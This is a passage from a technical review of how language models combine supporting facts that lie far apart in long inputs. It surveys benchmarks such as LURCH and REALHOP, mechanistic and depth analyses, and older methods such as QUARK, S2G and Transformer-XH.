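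| Model | 18 documents | 18 documents, gold ones named | Gold documents only | Share of loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23.3 | 33.3 | 40.5 | 59% |
| Ministral 8B | 21.1 | 26.9 | 37.4 | 36% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 30.5 | 37.9 | 41.6 | 67% |

Naming the gold documents in the prompt recovered between a third and two thirds of the drop in score that the distractors caused. The rest of the drop may remain because the models followed the instruction imperfectly, or because the distractors interfered with combining the facts after the models had found them. The gold-only score isn't a strict ceiling. On three-hop questions, Qwen2.5 7B scored 15.2% with only the gold documents but 18.2% when the prompt named them among 18 documents, with two in the beginning block and one in the middle. The instruction must therefore do more than help the model find the gold documents.

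Llama's score of 40.45% leaves about 60% of the questions wrong. Strict scoring explains some of these apparent synthesis failures, since Zhang and colleagues estimate that softer measures than exact match would add roughly 8 to 15 points on MuSiQue. That would put Llama between about 48% and 55%, with around half the questions still wrong.

The prompt probably matters too. Qwen2.5 7B scored only 19.6% when given just the two gold documents. In Huang and colleagues' study of document order, it answered 28.6% of MuSiQue questions correctly, even though it was given 20 documents and the questions required up to four hops. Adding distractors and hops is unlikely to make combining easier, so much of the difference must come from the prompts or the scoring.

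Qwen3 8B's results are another reason to doubt that most of the remaining errors are synthesis failures. Given only the gold documents, the model scored 42.5% normally and 44.7% in thinking mode, where it writes out its reasoning before answering. If it often found both facts but failed to connect them, writing out its reasoning should have raised the score by more than 2.2 points.

Thinking mode seems to have improved recognition more. Zhang and colleagues report that it kept accuracy high under misleading instructions, and that on NeoQA the model did at least as well with 18 documents as with the gold documents alone. It also produced about six times as much output, using 1,485 tokens per NeoQA question instead of 243. But the thinking model still missed some documents on MuSiQue, where distractors lowered its accuracy and naming the gold documents in the prompt raised it by 2.6 to 5.3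 points.

### Two questions about the same text

A researcher can also test recognition by asking the model about a single stated fact. In *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits*, Veseli, Chibane and colleagues wrote two yes-or-no questions for each of 400 short texts. In one text, Julie is younger than Julian and Samantha is younger than Julie. The *retrieval question* asks whether Julie is younger than Julian, which the text states. The *reasoning question* asks whether Samantha is younger than Julian, which requires combining both facts. The researchers placed each text at the beginning, middle or end of unrelated material and tested six models with 24 to 70 billion parameters.

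Depending on the model, reasoning accuracy was 72% to 82% when the model answered the retrieval question correctly and 35% to 52% when it did not. Position affected reasoning accuracy much less after a correct retrieval answer, and for some models hardly at all. This suggests that position bias in reasoning comes mostly from trouble finding the text.

The design probably exaggerates the link between the two answers, though. In the published examples, both questions in a pair generally have the same correct answer. A model that can't find the text and tends to answer "no" will then get both right or both wrong, even if neither answer depends on the other. This tendency could also explain how accuracy fell to 35%, below the 50% expected from guessing. The retrieval question also usually covers only one of the facts, so a correct answer doesn't show that the model found the rest.

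The same study contains a clearer case of synthesis failure. Without any surrounding material, Llama 3.1 70B correctly answered every retrieval question about objects moved between two boxes, but only 60% of the reasoning questions, not far above guessing. On comparisons such as the one about Julie, it answered all the retrieval and reasoning questions correctly. Whether a model can combine facts it has found therefore depends heavily on the kind of inference. The bell question, which chains two stated facts, is closer to the easy comparisons than to the box questions.

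Each text was a single block, so none of these results concern the distance between the facts.

### Reciting everything and still failing

The strongest evidence that models don't fail only because they can't find the relevant text is that they can recite it word for word and still answer less accurately when the input is long. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) inserted filler text between the information and the question in short problems, and separately asked models to recite both exactly. With about 30,000 tokens of input, Llama 3.1 8B recited 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems without error, but its accuracy on them was 24.2% lower than with the short versions.

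In one example, x1 is 100, x2 equals x1, and x3 is x2 + 46. With 25,000 blank spaces before the question, a model correctly wrote that x2 equals 100, but then wrote that it didn't have the value of x2 and couldn't work out x3. It had found every fact it needed but failed to combine them.

Distracting content can't explain all of the loss. Du and colleagues also masked the filler, so the models could attend only to the information and the question. At 30,000 masked tokens, Llama's accuracy at adding three variables from a list of 50 fell from 97% to 47%, and Mistral 7B's fell from 66% to 32%. The main remaining difference from the short version was the distance between the information and the question, which suggests a problem with how the models handle position. Larger commercial models did much better in a similar test with blank spaces as filler. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 made no mistakes on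 the addition task at any length, though both lost accuracy on some other tasks.

The models could find the information in a long input, and they could usually solve the problem in a short one, but they often failed when they had to do both at once. These results don't clearly fit either kind of failure. Mistral did far better when it first recited the information and then solved the problem from its recitation in a new, short prompt. Because all the information was in one block, the experiment doesn't show what happens when supporting sentences are far from each other.

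### How a transformer can link two facts

A transformer can chain two facts in a single pass, without writing anything down in between. Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?*, trained a small three-layer transformer to do this and worked out how it did so. Its inputs were lists of paired symbols followed by a query. In the same form, the bell passage would be the pairs bell–Voss, ceiling–Reck, Voss–Bergen and Reck–Lund, followed by the query "bell". The trained network works as follows:

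1. In the first layer, the second item of each pair copies the first. The vector for "Voss" now also contains "bell", and the vector for "Bergen" also contains "Voss".
2. In the second layer, the query "bell" attends to the item that contains a copy of "bell", which is "Voss", and copies it. The position of the query now holds the bridge entity.
3. In the third layer, that position uses "Voss" as its new query. It attends to the item that contains a copy of "Voss", which is "Bergen", and outputs it.

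The second and third steps match content, so in principle the distance between the two pairs should not matter, though position encodings can affect how well the vectors match.

The network learned this mechanism abruptly. Each training input had five chains, and after about 400 training steps the network had learned only to choose at random among the five end points. It could tell end points from bridge entities because a bridge entity appears in two pairs, once as the second item and once as the first, and the two appearances cancelled out in the network's output. After about 800 steps, it switched to the mechanism above and became almost perfectly accurate.

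Larger models can behave as if they were still guessing. Guo and colleagues gave Llama 2 7B short texts with invented names. Some texts placed a species in a genus and that genus in a family, and the model had to name the species' family. Adding one competing chain halved the probability of the correct answer. With more chains, the correct end point was about as probable as each wrong one. After brief fine-tuning on 1,000 examples with one competing chain, the model did well with as many as four. Guo and colleagues infer from the model's output probabilities and how it generalised that it had switched from guessing to the step-by-step mechanism. This evidence is less direct than that for the small network.

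Such a model would guess between Bergen and Lund for the bell. The small network attended to every end point while it was guessing, including the right one, but it didn't use the link that made that one right. Someone who saw only the answer "Lund" might conclude that the model had missed sentence 1.

Studies of facts that models have memorised describe a similar gap. *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (2024) treats recalling the bridge entity as the first hop and using it as the second. According to *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026), later work found that even when a model retrieves the bridge entity correctly, its higher layers often don't use it. This may be because the entity becomes available when too few layers remain for a second lookup.

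### How many layers a chain needs

After one layer of copying, the mechanism in the small network handles one hop per layer, so a chain of *k* hops takes *k* + 1 layers. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) proved in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* that far fewer layers can be enough. Their task uses strings of letters, such as "baebcabebdea". The last letter is *a*, and the letter after the previous *a* is *b*, which is the answer for one hop. For two hops, the network goes from that *b* to the previous *b* and takes the letter after it, *c*.

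They showed that a transformer with the following number of layers can solve the task for *k* hops:

$$L = \lfloor \log_2 k \rfloor + 2$$

The saving comes from doubling the number of hops at each layer once every position has stored where one hop leads. The next layer can work out where two hops lead, and the layer after that can work out four. Two hops take three layers, as in the small network, but 16 hops take six layers instead of 17. Sanford and colleagues found the same limits when they trained small transformers on strings of 100 letters. Networks with four layers learned up to four hops, those with five learned up to eight, and those with six learned up to 16.

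They also proved that the number of layers must grow at least in proportion to log *k*, where *k* is the number of hops, but the proof needs several assumptions. The number of hops must grow as a power of the input length, no faster than its square root. The network must be narrow compared with the number of hops and compute with limited precision. The proof also assumes a conjecture about how many rounds of communication parallel computers need to tell one ring of connected points from two rings half the size. The conjecture is that this number grows with the logarithm of the number of points.

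Depth is not an obvious obstacle for MuSiQue questions, which have at most four hops. Four layers would be enough in theory, and even a small language model such as the 24-layer Qwen2 has many more. But the theorem shows only that suitable weights exist, not that ordinary training finds them. It also assumes that each position can perform any calculation. And its hops only involve matching identical letters, while working out that "the person who cast the bell at Tarn" is Edda Voss may take several layers by itself.

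Recurrent networks need more depth or width than transformers for the same task, either at least *k* layers or a width that grows with the length of the input. A single-layer transformer can make up for its lack of depth by writing out intermediate steps, but unless it is very wide, it has to write at least *k* of them. This is one reason to expect thinking mode to help more as chains get longer.

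### Telling the failures apart from outside

Most users and many researchers see only a model's input and output, so they must infer the kind of failure from how the answers change. *Retrieval-Infused Reasoning Sandbox* (2026) does this systematically by testing each problem with four inputs: the problem alone, the problem with the concepts needed to solve it, the problem with only the relevant documents, and the problem with those documents among distractors. The difference in performance between the last two measures how much distractors hurt performance, as the gold-only comparison does for MuSiQue, but it can't show whether the distractors hid a document or disrupted the reasoning that followed.

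Studies also use different labels for the same error. *When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence* (2026) reports an average "composition failure" rate of 58.6% even when the evidence for every hop was in the model's context. It includes every wrong answer the model gave despite having the evidence, even if the model couldn't tell the evidence from noise, which would be a recognition failure here. In *MemTrace* (2026), a simple search program reached the evidence for 279 of 300 hard questions about long-term memory, but 220 of those remained unsolved. The study counts these as failures to use evidence, but the model could answer many hard questions when it received the evidence directly, which points to recognition at least as much as to synthesis.

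What a system records can also change how many reasoning errors evaluators count. *Beyond Retrieval Failure* (2026) compares two search systems, one of which keeps a register of what it still has to find out. If that system marks an item as settled too early, the evaluators can see the mistake and count it as a reasoning error. When the other system answers too early, they usually attribute the error to a missing passage. The system with the register can therefore appear to reason worse only because its mistakes are easier to see.

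Asking models for citations tests more directly whether they recognize the relevant sentences. In *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026) hid two facts in long book excerpts and asked models to cite every line their answers relied on. GPT-5 cited the main fact 95.1% of the time and the secondary one 98.6%, and Gemini 3 Flash cited both more than 99% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 cited the main fact 64.6% of the time and the secondary one only 21.4%. But the secondary fact was general knowledge, such as that brandade contains fish, so a model could answer correctly without the line. Banerjee and colleagues also warn that citing a line doesn't guarantee that the model's reasoning relied on it.

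For the bell passage, a researcher could ask a model who cast the bell, where Edda Voss grew up, and then the original question. If the model got either of the first two wrong, it probably had trouble recognising the relevant sentence. If it got both right but the original question wrong, it failed to connect the two sentences, but the reason would still be unclear. The second question contains Voss's name, which makes sentence 6 easy to find. With the original question, the model might never have worked out that it needed a sentence about Voss, or it might have found sentence 6 and failed to use it. To tell these apart, the researcher would need to look inside the network, for example by checking whether its internal state at the question ever represents "Voss", and whether changing that name to "Reck" there changes the answer to "Lund".

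## How much does scattered evidence still cost current models?

GPT-3.5, Qwen2.5 7B and most of the other models in the placement experiments were out of date by late 2026. Newer studies test stronger models on much longer inputs. But they mostly compare questions whose evidence happens to be scattered with questions whose evidence is close together, which makes it harder to tell what causes the errors.

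### Measuring scatter

In the largest of these studies, *Beyond Context Length* (October 2026), Qin, Barker and colleagues built LURCH, a benchmark of 6,550 questions about real documents of 32,000 to 256,000 tokens. They measured the length of the input and three properties of each question.

Suppose an input has *L* tokens and *N* separate passages of evidence. The first passage starts at token *a*₁, the last ends at token *b*ₙ, and all the passages together contain *S* tokens. *Scope* is the share of the input that is evidence, and *dispersion* is the share of the remaining text that lies between the first and last passages:

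$$\text{scope} = \frac{S}{L}, \qquad \text{dispersion} = \frac{(b_N - a_1 + 1) - S}{L - S}$$

If a 100,000-token input contains two 100-token passages of evidence, starting at tokens 10,000 and 60,000, then 49,900 of the 99,800 other tokens lie between them, so the dispersion is 0.5. If the second passage starts at token 11,000 instead, only 900 tokens lie between them, and the dispersion is about 0.009. The scope is 0.002 in both cases.

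*Reasoning depth* is the number of steps that have to happen one after another. A language model drew the derivation of each answer as a graph, with an arrow from each step to any step that uses its result. If *P* is the set of paths that end in a step producing the answer, and |*p*| is the number of steps on path *p*, then

$$\text{depth} = \max_{p \in P} |p|$$

Answering "Which film was released first, *Bichunmoo* or *Musa*?" takes two lookups and a comparison. The lookups don't depend on each other, so the depth is 2. The question about the bell also has a depth of 2, so depth doesn't distinguish comparisons from bridge questions.

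Dispersion is also a fairly rough measure. Three passages at tokens 10,000, 35,000 and 60,000 have the same dispersion as three at 10,000, 10,200 and 60,000, although the first two in the second set are almost adjacent. Dispersion is a proportion of input length, so a value of 0.5 means a distance of about 16,000 tokens in the shortest LURCH inputs and 128,000 in the longest.

The questions come from 17 existing datasets. The median input has 103,000 tokens, and the evidence makes up only 0.66% of it. For 11% of the questions, the evidence is a single block. Among the rest, the median dispersion is 0.39.

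Some of the datasets had no marked evidence. For these, Gemini 2.5 Pro searched for relevant passages, which Qin and colleagues expanded to whole paragraphs or tables. They kept a question only if another model answered it correctly three times from those passages alone. This shows that the passages are sufficient, but some may be unnecessary, and an unnecessary paragraph far from the others would make the evidence look more scattered than it is. For the HotpotQA questions, a quarter of the total, the marked evidence is the dataset's original context, so dispersion is a poor measure of the distance between the supporting sentences within it.

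### The cost in long documents

Qin and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Qwen3.8-27B and Qwen3.5-4B. Stronger models were already available, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, which the paper mentions but doesn't test. Each model answered every question three times, and the analysis predicts its average score *y* from the properties of the question:

$$\mathbb{E}[y] = \sigma\!\left(\alpha_t + \alpha_m + \sum_{k=1}^{4} \beta_k x_k\right), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

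The four *x*ₖ are the input length, scope, dispersion and depth, all on a logarithmic scale. αₜ accounts for differences in difficulty between datasets, αₘ accounts for differences in ability between models, and σ keeps the prediction between 0 and 1. Each βₖ describes how the score changes with one property when the other three stay the same.

This table shows the predicted change in score, in percentage points, when a property rises from the 25th to the 75th percentile within a dataset. The last two columns show how much the same rise in input length lowers the predicted score when the other property is low (25th percentile) or high (75th).

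| Property | Change in score | Cost of longer input, property low | Cost of longer input, property high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input length | −1.66 | | |
| Scope | −2.14 | 0.75 | 1.64 |
| Dispersion | −1.10 | 1.13 | 2.01 |
| Reasoning depth | −1.60 | 1.16 | 1.82 |

Scores were 1.10 points lower when the evidence was more dispersed (95% confidence interval 0.36 to 1.84), the smallest of the four effects. The models scored about 85% on average, so a point is small compared with the 15% they got wrong. The difference is also close to the drops of 1 to 3 points in the placement experiments, although those used other models and far shorter inputs.

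According to the abstract, performance "degrades sharply" with length when evidence is dispersed and stays relatively stable when it is localised. The table supports the direction of this claim, but the decline is hardly sharp. Longer inputs lower scores by 2.01 points when dispersion is high and by 1.13 when it is low. The drop is nearly twice as large at high dispersion, and the difference is statistically significant, but both drops are small and differ by less than one question in a hundred. Gemini 3.8 Flash gained 0.64 points with longer inputs at low dispersion and lost 0.85 at high dispersion.

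These figures compare fairly ordinary questions, and the gaps are wider at the extremes. When Qin and colleagues divided each dataset into thirds, models scored 6.5 points lower on questions in the top third for both scope and dispersion than on those in the bottom third for both. Models did worst on questions high in both dispersion and depth, scoring 8.0 points below average. But 62% of those questions come from SciTrek, a dataset in which models must count, sort and compare facts across scientific articles. Without SciTrek, scores for the same group were only 2.3 points below average.

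The three properties also help little in predicting which questions a model will get wrong. Adding them to a prediction based on the dataset, the model and the input length reduced the prediction error by 0.58%.

Scattered evidence may harm models somewhat more than the analysis shows. Errors in marking the evidence would tend to make this harm look smaller. The analysis also doesn't account for where the evidence sits in the input, so the advantage of evidence near the beginning or end could hide part of the harm. The check that a model could answer from the evidence alone also removed some questions that are hard even without any searching.

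The performance loss could also be smaller, because the study is observational and adjusting for scope and depth removes only some of the other differences between questions. To test for a causal effect, Qin and colleagues suggest varying the surrounding text while keeping the evidence fixed.

### Old and new models with competing chains

The distance between supporting sentences seems to matter less than whether the text contains another plausible chain of evidence. Tao and colleagues compared two generations of models on 73 of the MuSiQue questions they had rebuilt for REALHOP with invented names and complete competing chains. The earlier group was GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1, Doubao 1.5 Pro, Qwen Max, Qwen Turbo and GLM-4-Plus. The current group was DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Qwen 3.7 Max. The table shows average accuracy in percent.

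| Version of the questions | Earlier models | Current models |
|---|---|---|
| Original MuSiQue | 65.5 | 94.9 |
| Invented names and rewritten evidence | 58.8 | 93.0 |
| The same, with competing paths | 19.5 | 82.8 |

Accuracy fell by 46 points for the earlier models and 12 for the current ones between the original questions and the final version. Most of each drop came from the competing paths, which reduced the accuracy remaining after the rewriting by two thirds for the earlier models and about a ninth for the current ones.

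GPT-4o shows the older weakness most clearly. It lost less than 3 points when the names and evidence changed, but fell from 68.5% to 16.4% when competing paths were present. It could evidently follow these chains when there was only one. DeepSeek R1 did better than the rest of the earlier group but still fell from 72.6% to 37.0%. DeepSeek V4 Flash, a later model from the same company, fell only from 94.5% to 83.6%.

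With 73 questions, the standard error for a single model is around 5 points, so small differences between models in the same group mean little. The gap between the generations is far too large to be due to chance. The current models' score on the original questions is slightly inflated because Tao and colleagues first removed seven questions with faulty wording or answers. One asked for the child of Mahmoud Mirza's father, and all nine models reasonably answered "Mahmoud Mirza", which didn't match the answer key.

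The improvement shows that newer models are much better at rejecting a chain that almost fits the question. It is only weak evidence of how well they connect sentences that lie far apart, because a MuSiQue input is only 20 paragraphs long.

### The same kind of question in long documents

Long inputs with competing chains are still difficult for most models. Tao and colleagues wrote 216 further questions about invented facts and spread the evidence, including competing chains, through long documents from the LongBench v2 benchmark. The prompts range from about 11,000 to 575,000 tokens. Sixteen models answered each question three times, each at its highest supported reasoning effort.

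Claude Opus 5 came first with 82.6%, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol with 64.5%. Kimi K2.6 came last with 26.1%, and half the models scored below 37%. Six developers had both an earlier and a later version in the test. The table compares their scores with those on the original multiple-choice LongBench v2 questions.

| Earlier → later version | Original questions | New questions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 → Opus 5 | 64.8 → 70.4 | 52.6 → 82.6 |
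| Kimi K2.6 → K3 | 58.3 → 65.7 | 26.1 → 54.5 |
| Grok 4.5 → 4.6 | 66.7 → 65.3 | 27.2 → 42.4 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash → 3.6 Flash | 72.2 → 68.1 | 29.5 → 41.2 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max → 3.8 Max | 62.5 → 63.9 | 26.4 → 36.4 |
| GLM 5.2 → 5.3 | 61.6 → 64.8 | 27.2 → 30.9 |

Every later version did better on the new questions, and two gained about 30 points. This progress barely shows on the original questions, where all 16 models scored between 58.3% and 72.2%. Scores on the new questions were spread just as widely in a multiple-choice version (35.2% to 94.4%), so the answer format isn't the main reason for the difference.

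Another experiment suggests that the original questions seldom depend on widely scattered evidence. Tao and colleagues deleted one continuous fifth of each document, chosen at random, and retested three of the models. Accuracy fell by only 1.4 to 2.3 points on the original questions, but by 11.4 to 23.8 points on the new ones. The new questions depend on chains of evidence that run through the whole document, so a random cut is likely to remove at least one piece. A model can therefore do fairly well on a popular long-document benchmark without being good at combining distant evidence.

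The same three models had also answered the 790 rebuilt MuSiQue questions, with accuracy of about 84% for Gemini 3.6 Flash, 79% for DeepSeek V4 Flash and 68% for Qwen 3.7 Max. In the long documents, they scored 41.2%, 30.2% and 26.4%. These losses of 42 to 49 points are far larger than any in LURCH, but they can't all be attributed to scatter. The two sets contain different questions, and the long set has no version with the evidence close together or without the competing paths. Length, distance and competition could each account for much of the loss.

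Claude Opus 5's score makes it unlikely that the difficulty is built into transformers generally. Anthropic has since released the newer Opus 5.5.

### Facts hidden in a million characters

An experiment by Banerjee and colleagues (October 2026) comes closer to separating the effects of distance and competition. In one test, they hide a single sentence in book excerpts of 10,000 to 1 million characters, the longest of which exceed 200,000 tokens. The sentence might state that a character called Stuart has been vegan for years. The one-hop question asks who can't eat fish-based meals, and the two-hop question asks who can't eat brandade, which requires knowing that brandade contains fish.

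Each cell shows the percentage of one-hop questions answered correctly, followed by the percentage for two-hop questions. Each percentage is based on only 16 cases, so a single answer changes it by about 6 points.

| Model | 10,000 characters | 100,000 | 500,000 | 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 94 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100 / 69 | 100 / 81 | 100 / 69 | 100 / 81 |
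| GPT-4.1 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 88 | 88 / 75 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100 / 100 | 100 / 56 | 88 / 38 | 100 / 38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 / 88 | 100 / 81 | 75 / 38 | too long |

GPT-5 was almost unaffected by length. Gemini 2.5 Flash found the sentence in a million characters every time when the question mentioned fish, but only 38% of the time when it mentioned brandade. Gemini 3 Flash also did worse on two-hop questions, but its score was no lower at a million characters than at 10,000, so length can't be the reason. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, fell from 100% to 50% on one-hop questions and from 63% to 25% on two-hop ones.

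These two-hop questions each combine one planted sentence with a fact from general knowledge, so they don't require two distant sentences. The table does show that some models have more trouble finding a supporting sentence in a long text when the question doesn't describe it directly, as with sentence 6 of the bell passage.

In another test, Banerjee and colleagues filled the input with unrelated one-sentence facts and inserted two separate supporting facts at independent random positions. In a million characters, two random positions are about 330,000 characters apart on average. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash still answered at least 98% of the questions correctly at every length, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 93% to 100% up to 700,000 characters.

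This is the best evidence that distance alone barely lowers strong models' accuracy. If distance were enough to cause errors, accuracy should have fallen clearly at the longest inputs. But the questions come from only ten pairs of facts, and the surrounding facts are easy to tell apart from the supporting ones. The test has no misleading distractor like sentence 4 of the bell passage. Most models do badly on the long REALHOP questions, which have many such distractors.

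All the models in these two tests are older than the top models in Tao and colleagues' ranking. The paper's newest commercial models, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, were tested only in other experiments.

### Distance in pages or difference in meaning

Two studies of PDF documents reach opposite conclusions about distance. *DocScope* (May 2026) has 1,124 questions about documents averaging 51 pages, and 649 of the questions need evidence from more than one page. Feng, Zhou and colleagues gave models the whole document as page images. The most accurate models were Gemini 3.1 Pro (78.9%), Claude Opus 4.7 (76.0%) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (70.5%).

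Accuracy fell as the largest gap between neighbouring evidence pages grew. It also tended to fall when the evidence covered a longer span of the document or formed more separate clusters. The average position of the evidence had no clear effect. The results appear only as graphs, each relating accuracy to one factor. Evidence on ten pages will usually cover a longer span and form more clusters than evidence on two, so part of the apparent effect of distance may come from the amount of evidence.

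A second experiment in the paper puts an upper limit on how much scattered evidence lowers scores. Feng and colleagues gave four models only the pages with the evidence, which removed the distractors and most of the distance. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained 4.1 points and the open-weight Qwen3-VL-235B gained 11.6. Even if Sonnet's whole gain came from questions with several evidence pages, it would have gained only about 7 points on those questions. The largest gains came when the researchers also wrote out the relevant facts, which raised Sonnet to 92.0%. For a strong model, then, misreading tables and charts was a bigger problem than failing to find the pages or connect them across a long document.

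*Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (March 2026) found that the number of pages between pieces of evidence made no difference to accuracy, but that accuracy was 38 percentage points lower when the evidence came from contexts that differed in meaning. The study tested *agents*, models that search repeatedly and choose which pages to open, on 2,250 questions about a collection of 800 PDFs. Gemini 3 Pro scored highest at 82.2%, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 (80.6%) and GPT-5 (77.7%). Only 17.3% of the questions need more than one page, so the 38-point figure is probably imprecise.

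The agents' scores on different kinds of multi-page question also suggest that physical separation matters little. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 82.0% correctly when the evidence was in two or more documents, but 66.8% when it was on different pages of the same document. GPT-5 scored 74.0% and 60.1%. People using the same search tool, by contrast, did better within one document (79.6%) than across documents (72.0%).

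The difference between the two studies is less surprising given that an agent can skip the text between two pieces of evidence. If it opens pages 3 and 90 of a report, it receives them without the 86 pages in between, so the page gap should matter little. Evidence is still hard to gather when the two pages differ in meaning, because a search that finds one is unlikely to find the other.

Banerjee and colleagues measured this problem for a single search, using 50 questions that each require two to four facts from news articles. The search program's top ten passages contained at least one required fact for 82% of the questions, but all of them for only 19%. GPT-5 answered 60% of the questions correctly from these passages, and 86% when given every necessary article plus 20 irrelevant ones. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the search program had to choose from all 609 articles, but missing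 a passage clearly lowers accuracy much more than scatter did in LURCH.

For models that read the whole text, part of the apparent effect of distance may also come from differences in meaning between the pieces of evidence. Neighbouring pages of a report are usually about the same subject, but distant pages often aren't. Neither LURCH nor DocScope measures how similar the pieces of evidence are, so in both, any difficulty models have combining different subjects would look like an effect of distance. Separating the two effects would require some questions with similar evidence far apart and others with dissimilar evidence side by side.

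## What helps models use supporting sentences that are far apart?

Developers have tried selecting sentences to bring the supporting ones closer together, linking distant parts of the input directly, repeating the input, and training models on scattered evidence. The first two methods mostly addressed the limits of encoders around 2020, and newer designs have largely replaced them. Repeating the input and training on scattered evidence are meant for large language models.

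### Selecting sentences before reading

The ten paragraphs of a HotpotQA question average 1,106 tokens, more than twice what BERT accepts. An obvious solution is to pick the most promising sentences and read only those, which also removes much of the text between the supporting sentences. Groeneveld, Khot and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple Yet Strong Pipeline for HotpotQA*, built a system called QUARK that works in three steps:

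1. A BERT model scores each sentence for its relevance to the question. It sees the rest of the sentence's paragraph, but never two paragraphs at once.
2. QUARK collects sentences in order of score until it has nearly filled BERT's 512 tokens, and adds the title and first sentence of each paragraph it uses. A second BERT model answers the question from this shorter text.
3. A third BERT model scores all the sentences again, this time with the answer in its input, to decide which ones to name as supporting sentences.

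QUARK scored 81.2 answer F1 on the development questions. The best BERT system that modelled links between paragraphs scored 79.7, and the same system with a stronger encoder scored 81.0.

For 90% of the questions, QUARK's five top-ranked sentences included every marked one, while a perfect ranking would have needed three. The first step did this well even though it ought to fail on bridge questions, which don't describe the second supporting sentence. Groeneveld and colleagues conclude that finding the supporting sentences in HotpotQA is not itself a multi-hop problem, which fits the shortcuts that Min and colleagues found in the same dataset. The surrounding paragraph mattered more. To reach the same coverage, a smaller version of the scorer needed its top six sentences with the paragraph as input and its top ten without it.

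Kumar's filter also judged paragraphs one at a time, but it made answers much less accurate. QUARK had the advantage of training on the marked sentences. It also kept almost half of the text, so a sentence with a mediocre score could still be kept. In the bell passage, a scorer that can't tell sentence 4 from sentence 6 does no harm if there is room for both.

A more careful method uses the first selection to guide the second. *Graph-free Multi-hop Reading Comprehension* (Wu, Zhang and Zhao, 2021) presented S2G, which scores all ten paragraphs against the question, then uses the top one as a new question and scores the paragraphs again. Another encoder then processes the three best together and selects two. HotpotQA doesn't label which paragraph belongs to the first hop, so in training S2G treats the one with the answer as the first. It therefore learns to find the answer's paragraph and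 work back from there, whereas a reader would approach the bell question in the opposite order.

S2G chose exactly the two gold paragraphs for 95.8% of the questions, compared with 92.0% for an earlier system. The second round of scoring contributed little, since removing it from a smaller version lowered the result only from 93.4% to 92.7%. The reader model got 70.8% of the answers exactly right with the paragraphs S2G selected and 72.0% with the gold paragraphs, so selection mistakes lowered its score by about one point.

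One of those mistakes shows the danger of discarding text. The question asks which American car rental company belongs to a certain industry association. S2G found the association's paragraph, which lists Budget and Hertz among the members, then picked the paragraph about Hertz and dropped the one about Budget, the expected answer. After that, the reader had no way to recover. (Hertz is also an American company, so the question arguably has two correct answers.)

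Models with long context windows no longer need a selection step to fit the text in. Retrieval-augmented generation and agents that search repeatedly still select passages, and missing one can lower scores by many more points than it did on HotpotQA.

### Adding links between distant parts

Another approach keeps all the documents and gives the network a direct route between them. In *Transformer-XH*, Zhao, Xiong and colleagues (2020) ran each document through BERT's layers separately, so that words attended only to words in the same document. A special token at the start of each document served as its hub. In the last three layers, the hub of document τ also attended to the hubs of the documents linked to it:

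$$\hat h_\tau = \sum_{\eta \text{ linked to } \tau} \text{softmax}_\eta\!\left(\frac{\hat q_\tau \cdot \hat k_\eta}{\sqrt{d}}\right) \hat v_\eta$$

This is ordinary attention with documents in place of words. The network merges the result with the hub's own vector, and the other words of the document can use it in the next layer. Each of these layers carries information across one link, however long the documents are. The links were Wikipedia hyperlinks, such as the one from "Facebook" to "Harvard University" that helps answer a question about where Facebook was launched.

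Zhao and colleagues tested Transformer-XH on HotpotQA's harder setting, in which a system must search all of Wikipedia for its paragraphs. On bridge questions, it had an F1 of 66.3, against 56.9 for an earlier graph-based system with a comparable search program. Its lead was about half as large on comparison questions (65.8 against 60.9). The contrast was sharper on FEVER, a set of claims to check against Wikipedia. Transformer-XH scored 58.5 against a strong rival's 39.2 on claims that needed several sentences of evidence, but only 81.3 against 78.1 when one sentence was enough. The rival was still ahead by a fraction of a point across the whole test set, mainly because it did better on claims without enough evidence.

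The choice of links hardly mattered. Connecting every document to every other gave an F1 of 65.5 on bridge questions, while connecting them in a single chain, in random order, gave 20.7. The chain let information move only between neighbours, but distance can't explain the whole drop. A BERT model that read every document in isolation scored 42.2, so the chain must have disrupted something besides the links.

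Other systems of the period linked names instead of documents. A program finds the names in the text and connects two of them if they are identical or occur in the same sentence. In the bell passage, this connects "Tarn" to "Edda Voss" in sentence 1, "Edda Voss" to the same name in sentence 6, and that second mention to "Bergen". A *graph attention network* then updates each name's vector using the vectors of the names connected to it, so information can pass between sentences 1 and 6 without going through the four sentences in between.

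In *Is Graph Structure Necessary for Multi-hop Question Answering?*, Shao, Cui and colleagues (2020) rebuilt one of these systems around a stronger encoder, then removed the graph. The combined F1 for answers and supporting sentences went from 73.9 to 73.8. The graph helped only when they froze the encoder instead of training it on HotpotQA. In that case, removing the graph lowered F1 from 63.8 to 59.8, but replacing it with two ordinary transformer layers brought F1 back to 63.8.

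Graph attention is self-attention with most of the connections removed. The two are the same if every name is connected to every other. A trained transformer can learn which connections to ignore, and it can also make connections that the graph lacks. In one of Shao and colleagues' examples, "Sri Lanka" attends strongly to the swimmer Julian Bolling in the previous sentence, although the sentence containing "Sri Lanka" refers to him only as "he". An entity graph would miss that link, much as Multee missed the link between "them" and the LEGO parts.

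Adding an entity graph to S2G slightly lowered its scores, which supports the finding. But both systems had already cut the input to two or three paragraphs, so the experiments show only that attention can replace hand-built links across a few hundred words. They did not test long documents. Developers stopped building the graphs and relied on pre-trained transformers to learn the links.

### Repeating the input

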